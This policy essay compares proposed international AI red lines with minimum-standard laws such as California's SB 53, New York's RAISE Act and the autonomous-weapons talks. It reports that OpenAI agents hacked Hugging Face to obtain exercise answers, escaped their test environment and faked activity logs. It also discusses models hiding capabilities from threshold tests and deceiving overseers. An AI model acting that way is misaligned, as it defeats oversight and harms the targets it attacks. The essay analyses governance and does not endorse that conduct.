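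The hacking example is the most detailed. At minimum, it would cover tools that let novices steal login details on a mass scale, agents that carry out every stage of an attack on well-defended infrastructure, and systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. The third test depends on the defenders as well as the model, so a forbidden system could become lawful without changing if software companies learned to repair flaws within hours. The word "uncontrolled" leaves another gap, because a developer could still give the same agent to selected customers.

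The persuasion example would prohibit using a system on large populations if it demonstrably persuades better than human experts. A very persuasive chatbot that sells insurance to one customer at a time might escape the ban, as might a mediocre one that floods an election with messages. Participants in Athens discussed a broader rule that would bar the public release of any system shown to be capable of shifting beliefs or inducing romantic attachment on a scale that threatens the autonomy of many users.

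The children's example comes with two baselines, which would require systems for children to be assessed for their effect on children's rights before release and monitored continuously afterwards. Both closely follow recommendations from Athens.

These examples are not binding on any government. The campaign suggested that states endorse some initial red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026 and define more at the Geneva Dialogue in July. In late September, its organisers were still asking governments to open negotiations.

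### Limits on recursive self-improvement

A year after the Global Call, two of its organisers returned to the UN General Assembly with a narrower demand. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), dated 24 September, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little human involvement.

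The signatories put the limit on self-improving AI first because they think dealing with the other dangers depends on it. Addressing manipulation, rights violations or threats to security takes time, and AI already advances faster than institutions can respond. AI that improved itself would widen that gap.

Unlike most red lines, the demand is temporary and leaves open where the line falls. It is for a moratorium that would last only until the research becomes safe, and it asks governments to build a common, independently verified threshold from the limits that AI companies have set for themselves. Those limits have differed. In late 2025, OpenAI's framework treated the danger as critical if AI produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained over several months, while Anthropic's highest threshold was two years of average past progress within one year.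 Governments would have to choose between such measures, and a company close to reaching the stricter one would lobby for the other.

Three further demands accompany the limit:

- An independent authority should make developers show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including systems they use only inside the company.
- Auditors, not companies, should decide what to test and should be free to publish.
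- Companies should have to report and investigate serious incidents publicly, and governments should prepare an international response that includes ways to shut systems down.

All three are baselines. The rule about internal use is essential to the red line, because a company could automate its research for months without releasing anything.

Four texts now contain a red line on self-improvement, but they forbid different things. Suppose a researcher authorises a team of AI agents to design and train a stronger model, and the agents spend a month doing so without further help. The Beijing statement would probably forbid this, since it requires human assistance as well as approval. The Global Call's example would permit it, because a human authorised it. The ban discussed in Athens, on systems that update their own internal settings while running, would not cover the agents either, since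 they built a new model and left themselves unchanged. It might well cover an ordinary spam filter that learns from each message. Whether the September statement forbids the agents' work would depend on how fast it went.

By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed the new statement. On 29 July, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders had warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Türk had already asked for a limit. Brakel (2026) backed him in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Brakel also wanted countries to invest in technology that could verify a future deal between the United States and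 China through computer hardware.

Governments have not gone as far as the campaigners, who want a company that crosses a capability threshold to stop. The campaigners' statement builds on the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore issued on 21 September. The leaders ask for testing before release, common standards and shared incident reports. They also suggest an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but they do not propose a ban.

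The day after the leaders' statement, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would not take part in any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A limit on AI self-improvement that American companies could ignore would leave out much of the research it is meant to slow.

### Which prohibitions recur

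The table shows how the main lists treat each prohibition. "Use", "behaviour" and "capability" describe what the wording forbids, even where the drafters chose a different label. A dash means the list has no such red line.

| Prohibition | UNESCO, 2021 | IDAIS, 2024 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Athens, 2025, from The Future Society | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Use | – | Use | – | – |
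| Mass surveillance | Use | – | Use | Use, if political | – |
| AI deciding a nuclear launch | – | – | Use | Capability | US and China, 2024: use |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | – | Behaviour | Behaviour | Behaviour | – |
| Self-copying | – | Capability | Capability | – | – |
| Self-improvement | – | Capability | Capability | Behaviour | September 2026 statement: use |
| Major cyberattacks | – | Capability | Capability | – | – |
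| Deceiving overseers | – | Capability | – | Capability, for hidden messages between models | – |
| Seeking power | – | Behaviour | – | Use, as limits on access to money and hardware | – |
| No reliable off switch | – | – | Capability | – | – |
| Passing as human | – | – | Use | – | – |
| Superhuman persuasion | – | – | Use and capability | Capability | – |
| Sexual images of children | – | – | Use | Capability | – |
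| Autonomous weapons | – | – | Use | Use | – |
| Encouraging suicide or self-harm | – | – | – | Behaviour | – |
| AI deciding criminal penalties | – | – | – | Use | – |
| Direct AI control of critical infrastructure | – | – | – | Use | – |

A prohibition on self-improvement appears in more of these texts than any other. Prohibitions on mass surveillance, nuclear launch and help with weapons of mass destruction each appear in three.

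Much of the apparent agreement among these groups comes from borrowing. The Global Call credits its nuclear example to the United States and China, its surveillance example to UNESCO and its self-replication example to American and Chinese scientists. The Future Society also helped to organise the Global Call, ran the Athens meeting and co-wrote the September statement. The Beijing scientists and the UNESCO states drew up their lists independently of this campaign, so overlap between them would be better evidence of agreement, but the two lists have no items in common.

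Some prohibitions are hard to word, so their phrasing varies from list to list. The Beijing scientists worded their prohibition on power-seeking in general terms. Participants in Athens discussed more concrete rules with a similar purpose, such as denying advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on, large financial services and cloud computing. An inspector can more easily check whether a model has a bank account than whether it has gained undue influence. But participants doubted that such rules would hold, because a capable model might find a technical workaround or persuade people to act for it.

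Other prohibitions appear in only one list because they come from a particular tradition. The rule that no AI may decide criminal penalties or separate a child from its parents comes from the human rights part of the Athens discussion. The infrastructure rule would let AI recommend an action on a power grid but require a human to step in before the AI could carry it out. Participants expected some governments to resist this rule because slow adoption of AI also has economic costs.

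### Old law and new law

Several of the proposed red lines restate existing prohibitions. Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, and making sexual images of children is a crime in most countries. A new red line would mainly clarify that these rules apply when AI does part of the work.

Several Athens participants wanted to avoid a new treaty on weapons of mass destruction. They feared that new negotiations would produce something weaker than the existing conventions, and preferred to ask courts to interpret those conventions as covering AI. This would be quicker if it worked, but the conventions bind states, so a ruling would constrain an AI company only if its government enforced it.

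Autonomous weapons are discussed in a separate forum. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in September that ministers and UN officials wanted treaty negotiations to begin in November.

The red lines on self-copying, self-improvement, deception and off switches have no comparable basis in older law. They concern abilities that legislators had little reason to regulate when no machine had them. People worried about losing control of AI care most about these lines, which also need the most new law.

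### How to choose among candidates

Participants in Athens assessed whether states could accept possible red lines politically, whether anyone could measure a violation, and whether the definition was clear. The resulting ideas had "notable support", but The Future Society said that participants had not reached full consensus.

Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons did fairly well as a candidate for prohibition. The treaties supply a definition, although participants thought rivalry between the major powers would obstruct anything new. Self-improvement was harder to measure. It happens by degrees and has already begun, so participants expected any threshold to look arbitrary. The effects of manipulation vary from person to person and often come late, which makes it hard to prove that an AI system caused them. Several participants objected to the industry's demand for quantifiable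 evidence before anyone acts, because harms that are hard to quantify might never meet it.

That is a good objection, and it applies to the method as well as the industry. If a candidate must be measurable, the list will favour harms that laboratories can test for. Political feasibility can also distort a list. Participants noted that red lines based on human rights have limited reach when many states are not democracies. A list limited to what every government could accept would probably exclude the ban on political surveillance.

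Human rights groups met in Geneva on 8 July 2026, straight after the UN's first Dialogue. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) summarises the meeting, which drew 180 people, including 70 from civil society and 17 from industry. In a session that the UN human rights office helped to organise, participants discussed how to define red lines. Participants wanted to derive the red lines from international human rights law, and to prohibit or suspend AI uses, applications or characteristics that are fundamentally incompatible with rights and dignity.

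They added two criteria that the Athens method lacks. First, people harmed by AI should help decide where the lines go, and the decision should consider economic and social rights as well as civil and political ones. Second, scale should count, because a practice that is tolerable in one place can become inherently objectionable when it spreads. Their examples were mass surveillance and the construction of very large data centres.

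Data centres appear on none of the other lists and fit awkwardly with the idea of a red line. A red line forbids something whatever its benefits, but nobody at the meeting seems to have proposed forbidding data centres as such. If the harm comes from the total, somebody has to limit the total, and a limit on size or water use works more like a planning rule than a prohibition. The scale criterion suits surveillance better. A network of cameras that tracks everyone across a city is a great threat, even if each camera is the same as one outside a bank, which threatens very little on its own.

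The two meetings also disagreed about evidence. Participants in Athens reached a strong consensus for compulsory independent testing of models before release, and many feared that red lines would be purely symbolic without technical verification. Participants in Geneva urged policymakers to use harms already documented by rights groups as evidence instead of waiting for scientific consensus. Each approach suits the kind of harm it addresses. A benefits office that wrongly cuts people off leaves records and witnesses that a government can act on. Testing is the only way to find out beforehand whether a model could copy itself across the internet.

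## The case for putting minimum standards first

Starting with minimum standards is compatible with red lines. Supporters expect governments to agree on standards sooner than on bans, and to write better bans afterwards. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay presented their version of this view as "no regret" actions that the UN could take immediately and without downside.

They want the UN's "common reference baseline for safety" to rest on human rights law and to draw on existing texts. Besides the Hiroshima code and the UNESCO recommendation, they list the OECD's AI principles, the companies' Seoul commitments, and technical standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Governments could then see which minimum standards already exist and decide what to build first at home. They also propose a few small "regulatory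 sandboxes", in which regulators from several countries would test products together, as financial regulators already do.

The Hiroshima code would contribute duties to a baseline, such as testing systems before release, reporting their limits publicly and securing them against theft. The ISO and NIST standards would contribute methods for organisations to identify, measure and manage risk. None of these texts specifies how much risk is acceptable, so a baseline built only from them would leave that decision to each developer or government.

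Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, suggest how states could turn such material into an agreement. States would negotiate a "roadmap" with annexes over about two years. The annexes would contain the framework for testing frontier systems, minimum requirements for classifying and disclosing risks, and templates for mutual recognition, under which one country accepts paperwork prepared for another. Each country would keep its own laws, because "interoperability does not require uniformity". However, the Dialogue is not a negotiating forum, so states would have to agree to turn its discussions into a negotiation.

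Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends starting with smaller coalitions of willing countries. It considers Costa Rica's package of shared terms and compatible incident reports achievable by 2027 because the measures are technical and "not overtly political". It also concedes that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China, so the laws of individual American states matter a great deal.

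### What a baseline contains

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows on 1 January 2027. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, shows that New York copied much of its act's text from California's.

Both laws aim at catastrophic risk. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

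The first duty of a large developer under SB 53 is to write, publish and comply with a safety protocol called a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, and how it manages models it uses only internally. The company makes these choices itself. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. The company must review its framework every year and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

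A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the day it releases a new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Neither law specifies a test that every model must take or a result it must achieve.

Both laws require a large developer to disclose how far outsiders took part in its assessments, but neither requires it to involve outsiders. Illinois went further on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which requires annual third-party audits, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). California has begun to regulate the auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that two laws signed in September set criteria for independent verification organisations and create a register of auditors by 2029.

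The security duty mainly concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's list covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and stolen weights or loss of control when they lead to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

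The last part protects staff who raise concerns. According to the National Law Review, California prohibits retaliation against them, requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, and lets successful whistleblowers recover their legal fees. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies, so the law protects fewer people than the bill's supporters wanted.

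| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same |
| "Large" developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
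| Independent audit | Not required | Not required |
| Protection for staff specific to frontier AI | Yes | No |
| Regulator's power to add rules | No similar power | Yes |

### The release ban that New York removed

The version of New York's law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that would pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (JD Supra). Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and the amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the prohibition (Cooley). It also removed the requirement for an annual independent audit and the protections for staff, and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

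The amended act still forbids one kind of release. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a statement of its ownership and contact details. A developer that operates one without filing faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

Supporters of standards can cite this as evidence that governments accept disclosure more readily than bans. The clause was deleted even though it was milder than a true red line. The law left "unreasonable" undefined, and under that term a regulator could weigh a model's risks against its benefits.

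But New York also dropped the audit requirement, an ordinary baseline, after negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern. Each of the deleted duties could have stopped a release or exposed a company to outside scrutiny. The episode is therefore better evidence that undemanding rules pass easily than that baselines do.

### Harms that nobody listed

Tests and incident reports can reveal risks that the drafters of a ban did not foresee. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay cite Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. He warned that so many financial institutions depend on the same few AI models and cloud providers that one exploited weakness could spread rapidly. None of the main lists of red lines would stop a bank from using a popular model, but testing might find the weakness, and a prompt report could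 warn other banks.

This advantage depends on how broadly lawmakers define an incident, and California's definition was too narrow to cover its first major case. Mission Local reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity exercise, and that some faked parts of their activity logs. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency services office said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law's list of reportable incidents centres on death, injury and dangerous deception outside an evaluation.

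California's legislators had in effect made the mistake that supporters of standards attribute to bans, by listing the reportable events in advance. A broader trigger, such as any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, would have covered the hack. The emergency services office replied that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable, because a regulator can miss an important report among thousands of trivial ones, but a model breaking out of its test environment is not a trivial incident.

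### Evidence for later rules

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the problem SB 53 is supposed to solve. Legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but they leave people exposed if they wait. Singer and colleagues argue that a law can ease this dilemma by generating evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and public bodies check those disclosures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed this approach before the bill passed.

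Supporters of standards expect this evidence to show where a ban is needed. If several companies reported that their models had tried to copy themselves to outside computers, legislators would know that this happens and could describe the behaviour precisely. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that California will start publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports in 2027. The foundation favours building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". People who fear an irreversible catastrophe would answer that a risk might first be demonstrated by the catastrophe itself. The Hugging Face hack suggests that there will sometimes be a warning first, but one isn't guaranteed.

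Most of what the public knows about that hack did not come from legally required reports. KQED reported that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and that OpenAI acknowledged its part days later. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities well before that period, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. This is a strong argument for compulsory reporting, but it also shows that SB 53 does not yet produce the evidence its supporters promise.

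### Rules that can change

California responded quickly. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two auditing laws on 9 September. He then ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

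New York's regulator can add reporting requirements without a new law, which makes it easier to keep up with the technology. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than lawmakers can write detailed technical rules.

Flexible rules can also become weaker, as New York's did within four months of the governor's first signature. An international baseline would be slower to change in either direction unless states delegated the details to a technical body, which they would have to trust not to lower the standard under pressure.

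### Existing practice and lower costs

Minimum standards also build on work that companies already do. The New York legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them disclosed enough. Making the practice compulsory adds little burden for the careful companies and obliges the others to catch up. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that SB 53 requires developers to describe how their frameworks align with recognised standards, such as NIST's risk management framework or ISO/IEC 42001. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on published frameworks, both in the three states' laws and in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts.

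If countries use compatible tests, a company can test once and submit the results in all of them. Chatham House thinks this would especially help developers in poorer countries, which can least afford to certify the same product several times. New York's law applies the idea on a small scale. If the regulator decides that a federal incident-reporting rule is at least as strict as the state's, a developer can follow the federal rule and send New York a copy of the report.

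Without such coordination, baselines can add to the problem. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed California's auditing laws because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. Even if two governments agree on a test and accept the same laboratory's result, they may still disagree about whether the model is safe enough to sell.

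### Does the minimum become the maximum?

Critics fear that a minimum standard will end up as the most that anyone does. Their best example is New York, where the legislature passed a bill stricter than California's SB 53 and the governor then negotiated it down until it largely matched California's text. SB 53 also sets a maximum for California's cities and counties. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, it overrides any rule they have adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

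The same thing could happen nationally. By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned against using California's law as the national rule, and quoted Newsom's admission that it "does a little, not enough".

Supporters can answer that the American minimum has risen since SB 53 passed. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the three states' laws as layers that legislators apparently coordinated. California required disclosure, New York added an oversight office and faster reporting, and Illinois added audits. New York's act also states that its duties add to those in any other law. The states could make these additions because no higher authority had forbidden them. An international baseline would be safest with a clause that leaves every country free to demand more.

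It is harder to tell whether companies do more than the law requires. OpenAI published details of the hack even though it had no duty to report it to California. But the victim had already revealed the breach, so this is weak evidence of how a company would behave if nobody else knew.

### Does paperwork replace safety?

A company can write an impressive framework and then ignore it. ARI points out that SB 53 includes no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

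Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the allegation. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a breach would be especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said the law only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

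Supporters reply that an enforceable promise is better than a voluntary one. Before SB 53, a company that broke its own safety plan risked little more than bad publicity. Now it risks a fine, although $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Audits would make violations easier to detect, and Illinois has made them compulsory. But the Illinois auditors check a company against its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

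### Can a developer comply and still release something dangerous?

Under the laws of California and New York, a developer could find that its model gives expert help with a biological weapon, publish an honest summary of that finding and release the model the same day. Neither law would forbid this unless the company's own framework did.

A law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks can in effect enforce red lines that the companies write themselves. In New York, if a company's framework commits it not to release a model above a certain level of danger and it releases one anyway, the attorney general can seek a penalty. But the company can change that red line, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

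A stricter California bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face hack. Newsom said the bill applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. In September 2026 Wiener joined the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws in calling for AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). All three legislators had passed binding standards and evidently thought those standards left too much uncovered.

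Bogantes Zamora and Finlay's proposal is stronger than either state's law on this point, because companies would be held to common capability thresholds and could no longer choose their own. But governments would then have to decide which test results are too dangerous to allow, just as the people drafting red lines must.

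## The case for combining bans with minimum standards

Neither California's law nor New York's itself prohibits a developer from releasing a model it knows to be dangerous. A ban would close that gap, but a regulator would struggle to enforce it without tests of what the model can do. People who want both kinds of rule argue that the ban establishes what must not happen, and the standards produce the tests and reports that show whether it has happened.

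The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents illustrates the argument for combining bans with minimum standards such as reporting duties. A ban would have made the agents' escape from their test environment a violation, which a reporting duty alone would not have done. But without a duty to report it to the state, the escape might have stayed secret.

There are two main ways to combine bans with minimum standards. In the first, both apply to the same systems, and a developer meets the standards to prove it is keeping to the ban. Chinese and Western scientists proposed this for frontier systems in 2024. In the second, the two-tier approach, states ban some systems outright and set standards for the rest. The EU's AI Act has both tiers, and many states want the same structure for autonomous weapons.

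Guterres supports both kinds of rule in a looser sense. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked the Security Council on 24 November 2026 for common baselines for frontier systems and urgent negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The two requests cover different technologies, so a state could grant one and refuse the other.

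### The Venice proposal

IDAIS, the forum whose scientists drew up the Beijing red lines, met again in Venice in September 2024. In Beijing the scientists had already wanted developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) adds a procedure, the "Safety Assurance Framework", under which developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that the systems they develop or deploy will stay within the lines. It would work roughly like this:

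1. Experts and governments set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line.
2. Developers regularly test their models for worrying capabilities. Before release, independent auditors check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records. A model below the thresholds needs only limited testing.
3. If a model exceeds a threshold, its developer must submit a safety case. States could also require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trains the model further or releases it.
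4. After release, the developer and the authorities monitor the model and record incidents. Automatic checks shut it down if someone runs it in conditions that the safety case did not cover.

The scientists want a safety case because they think testing gives only a "coarse-grained" picture of a model. A tester who tries ten thousand prompts learns how the model responds to those prompts and may miss one that defeats its safeguards. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the design itself is safe.

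It is less clear how convincing the safety case must be. One copy of the statement requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. The version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* requires the developer to show a low probability of harm. Neither version specifies how low, so each authority would have to choose a number or leave the decision to its experts.

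The thresholds that determine which models need a safety case are a weak point, because developers check whether a model has reached them using the same coarse-grained tests that the scientists consider inadequate. A model that hid a dangerous ability would seem to be below the threshold, so it would avoid the stricter scrutiny. Lower thresholds would reduce this risk, but developers would then have to write safety cases for many harmless models.

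The safety case could also come too late. The framework requires it only before deployment, but a system could cross the Beijing lines on self-copying and self-improvement while still in the laboratory. Expert approval before further training would cover that earlier stage, but the scientists only suggest that states could require it.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose testers have seen a new model complete some of the steps needed to copy itself to outside computers, but never all of them, so they cannot tell whether it is able to do so. Under an ordinary prohibition, the model stays on the market because the authority has to prove a violation. The same uncertainty keeps it off the market under the Venice proposal, which requires the developer to prove that the model will not cross the line.

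One argument for moving the burden of proof to the developer is that it already has the training records, the engineers who built the model and the computers to run experiments. A regulator would have to obtain all of this before it could prove anything. The other argument is that a wrongly delayed release can go ahead later, whereas nobody can reverse a catastrophe. This is persuasive for the worst risks, but delay also harms patients if the model would have helped doctors find a treatment sooner.

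When Guterres launched his child safety pledge in July 2026, he said that nobody lets a medicine reach a child until someone has proved it safe, and that "we test every toy". A drug company has to run trials and persuade a regulator before it can sell a drug, while a toy maker only has to pass tests for known hazards, such as small parts that a child could swallow. The pledge requires child-specific testing and independent oversight, which is closer to the rule for toys, although Johnson, in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, summarised it as making developers prove that their technology is safe. The Venice proposal is closer to the rule for medicines, but only for models above the thresholds.

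If no developer can write a convincing safety case for a model above the thresholds, the framework becomes a ban on all such models. Some of the scientists might accept that. They wrote that the science needed to control such advanced systems does not exist yet, and that in the longer term states should prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks. A government that expects large benefits from those models would object that it had agreed only to a standard.

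### Two tiers for autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They adopted this treaty in 1980 to ban or limit weapons that cause more suffering than fighting requires or that strike civilians and soldiers alike. Løvold (2026) explained in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that each of the treaty's five protocols covers one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. They last adopted one in 2003.

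The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, published an influential two-tier proposal in 2021. States would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and any that target people. For other autonomous weapons, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles, states would limit the targets, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which they operate. A person would have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off. In August 2026 the ICRC's president and Guterres jointly asked states to adopt clear prohibitions and restrictions, according to Digi.no's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»*.

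In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty or voluntary guidance. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a "rolling text" from 2024 onwards, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The chair's drafts of 2024 and 2025 proposed a narrower ban than the ICRC's. They would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully under the existing laws of war, for instance because they are inherently indiscriminate. For all other autonomous weapons, militaries would have to keep people in control, limit the targets, duration and area of an attack where necessary, and review the legality of new weapons.

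The two versions of the ban differ greatly. The ICRC's version would prohibit a drone that reliably distinguishes soldiers from civilians and kills only soldiers, because it targets people. The chair's drafts would probably allow that drone, subject to the rules of the second tier. The drafts' narrower ban covers weapons that are already unlawful, so governments would give up little by accepting it, and their agreement would be weak evidence that states can agree on a new ban.

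The experts reached agreement in early September 2026. According to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had accepted a text defining autonomous weapons. The definition covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by its operator.

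Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), called the experts' report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but found its definition unclear. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The agreed text requires only that components operate together, so it might cover any networked sensor that could help choose a target. Militaries might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not a weapon.

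A broad definition does less damage in a minimum standard, where it adds legal reviews, than in a ban, where it could outlaw a whole network. States may therefore need a narrower definition for the ban.

### The wording on human control

The ICRC wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The chair's drafts used a softer phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves out the word "control".

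These differences could matter in combat. Suppose a commander orders a missile to search an area of sea and strike any enemy warship it finds. The commander has clearly exercised judgement by choosing the area and the type of target. It is harder to say whether the commander controls the strike, because the missile selects which ship to hit and when.

On the final day of the talks, the American and Russian delegations removed a much more concrete requirement from the September text, according to Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarised a *Washington Post* investigation. The draft had required people to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The delegations also deleted the requirements that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that users take ethical considerations into account. They spent nearly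 15 hours revising the document, with no cameras or civil-society observers in the room.

### Who backed a treaty

Automated Decision Research found that 76 states had supported negotiations based on the experts' text by the end of the September session. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, which is more than half of its members. The organization has also recorded 130 states, inside and outside the convention, that have expressed general support for a binding instrument at some point.

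The General Assembly voted by even larger margins, adopting resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023 and by 166 to 3 in December 2024. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

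The October vote overstates support for a treaty, because "an instrument" could be voluntary. Three weeks later, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a much lower count from the CCW's review conference, though the CCW has fewer members than the General Assembly.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. In October they proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

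The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated decisions about targets.

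### The November review conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The talks ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, when Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

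The expert group will draft this instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide only after that whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

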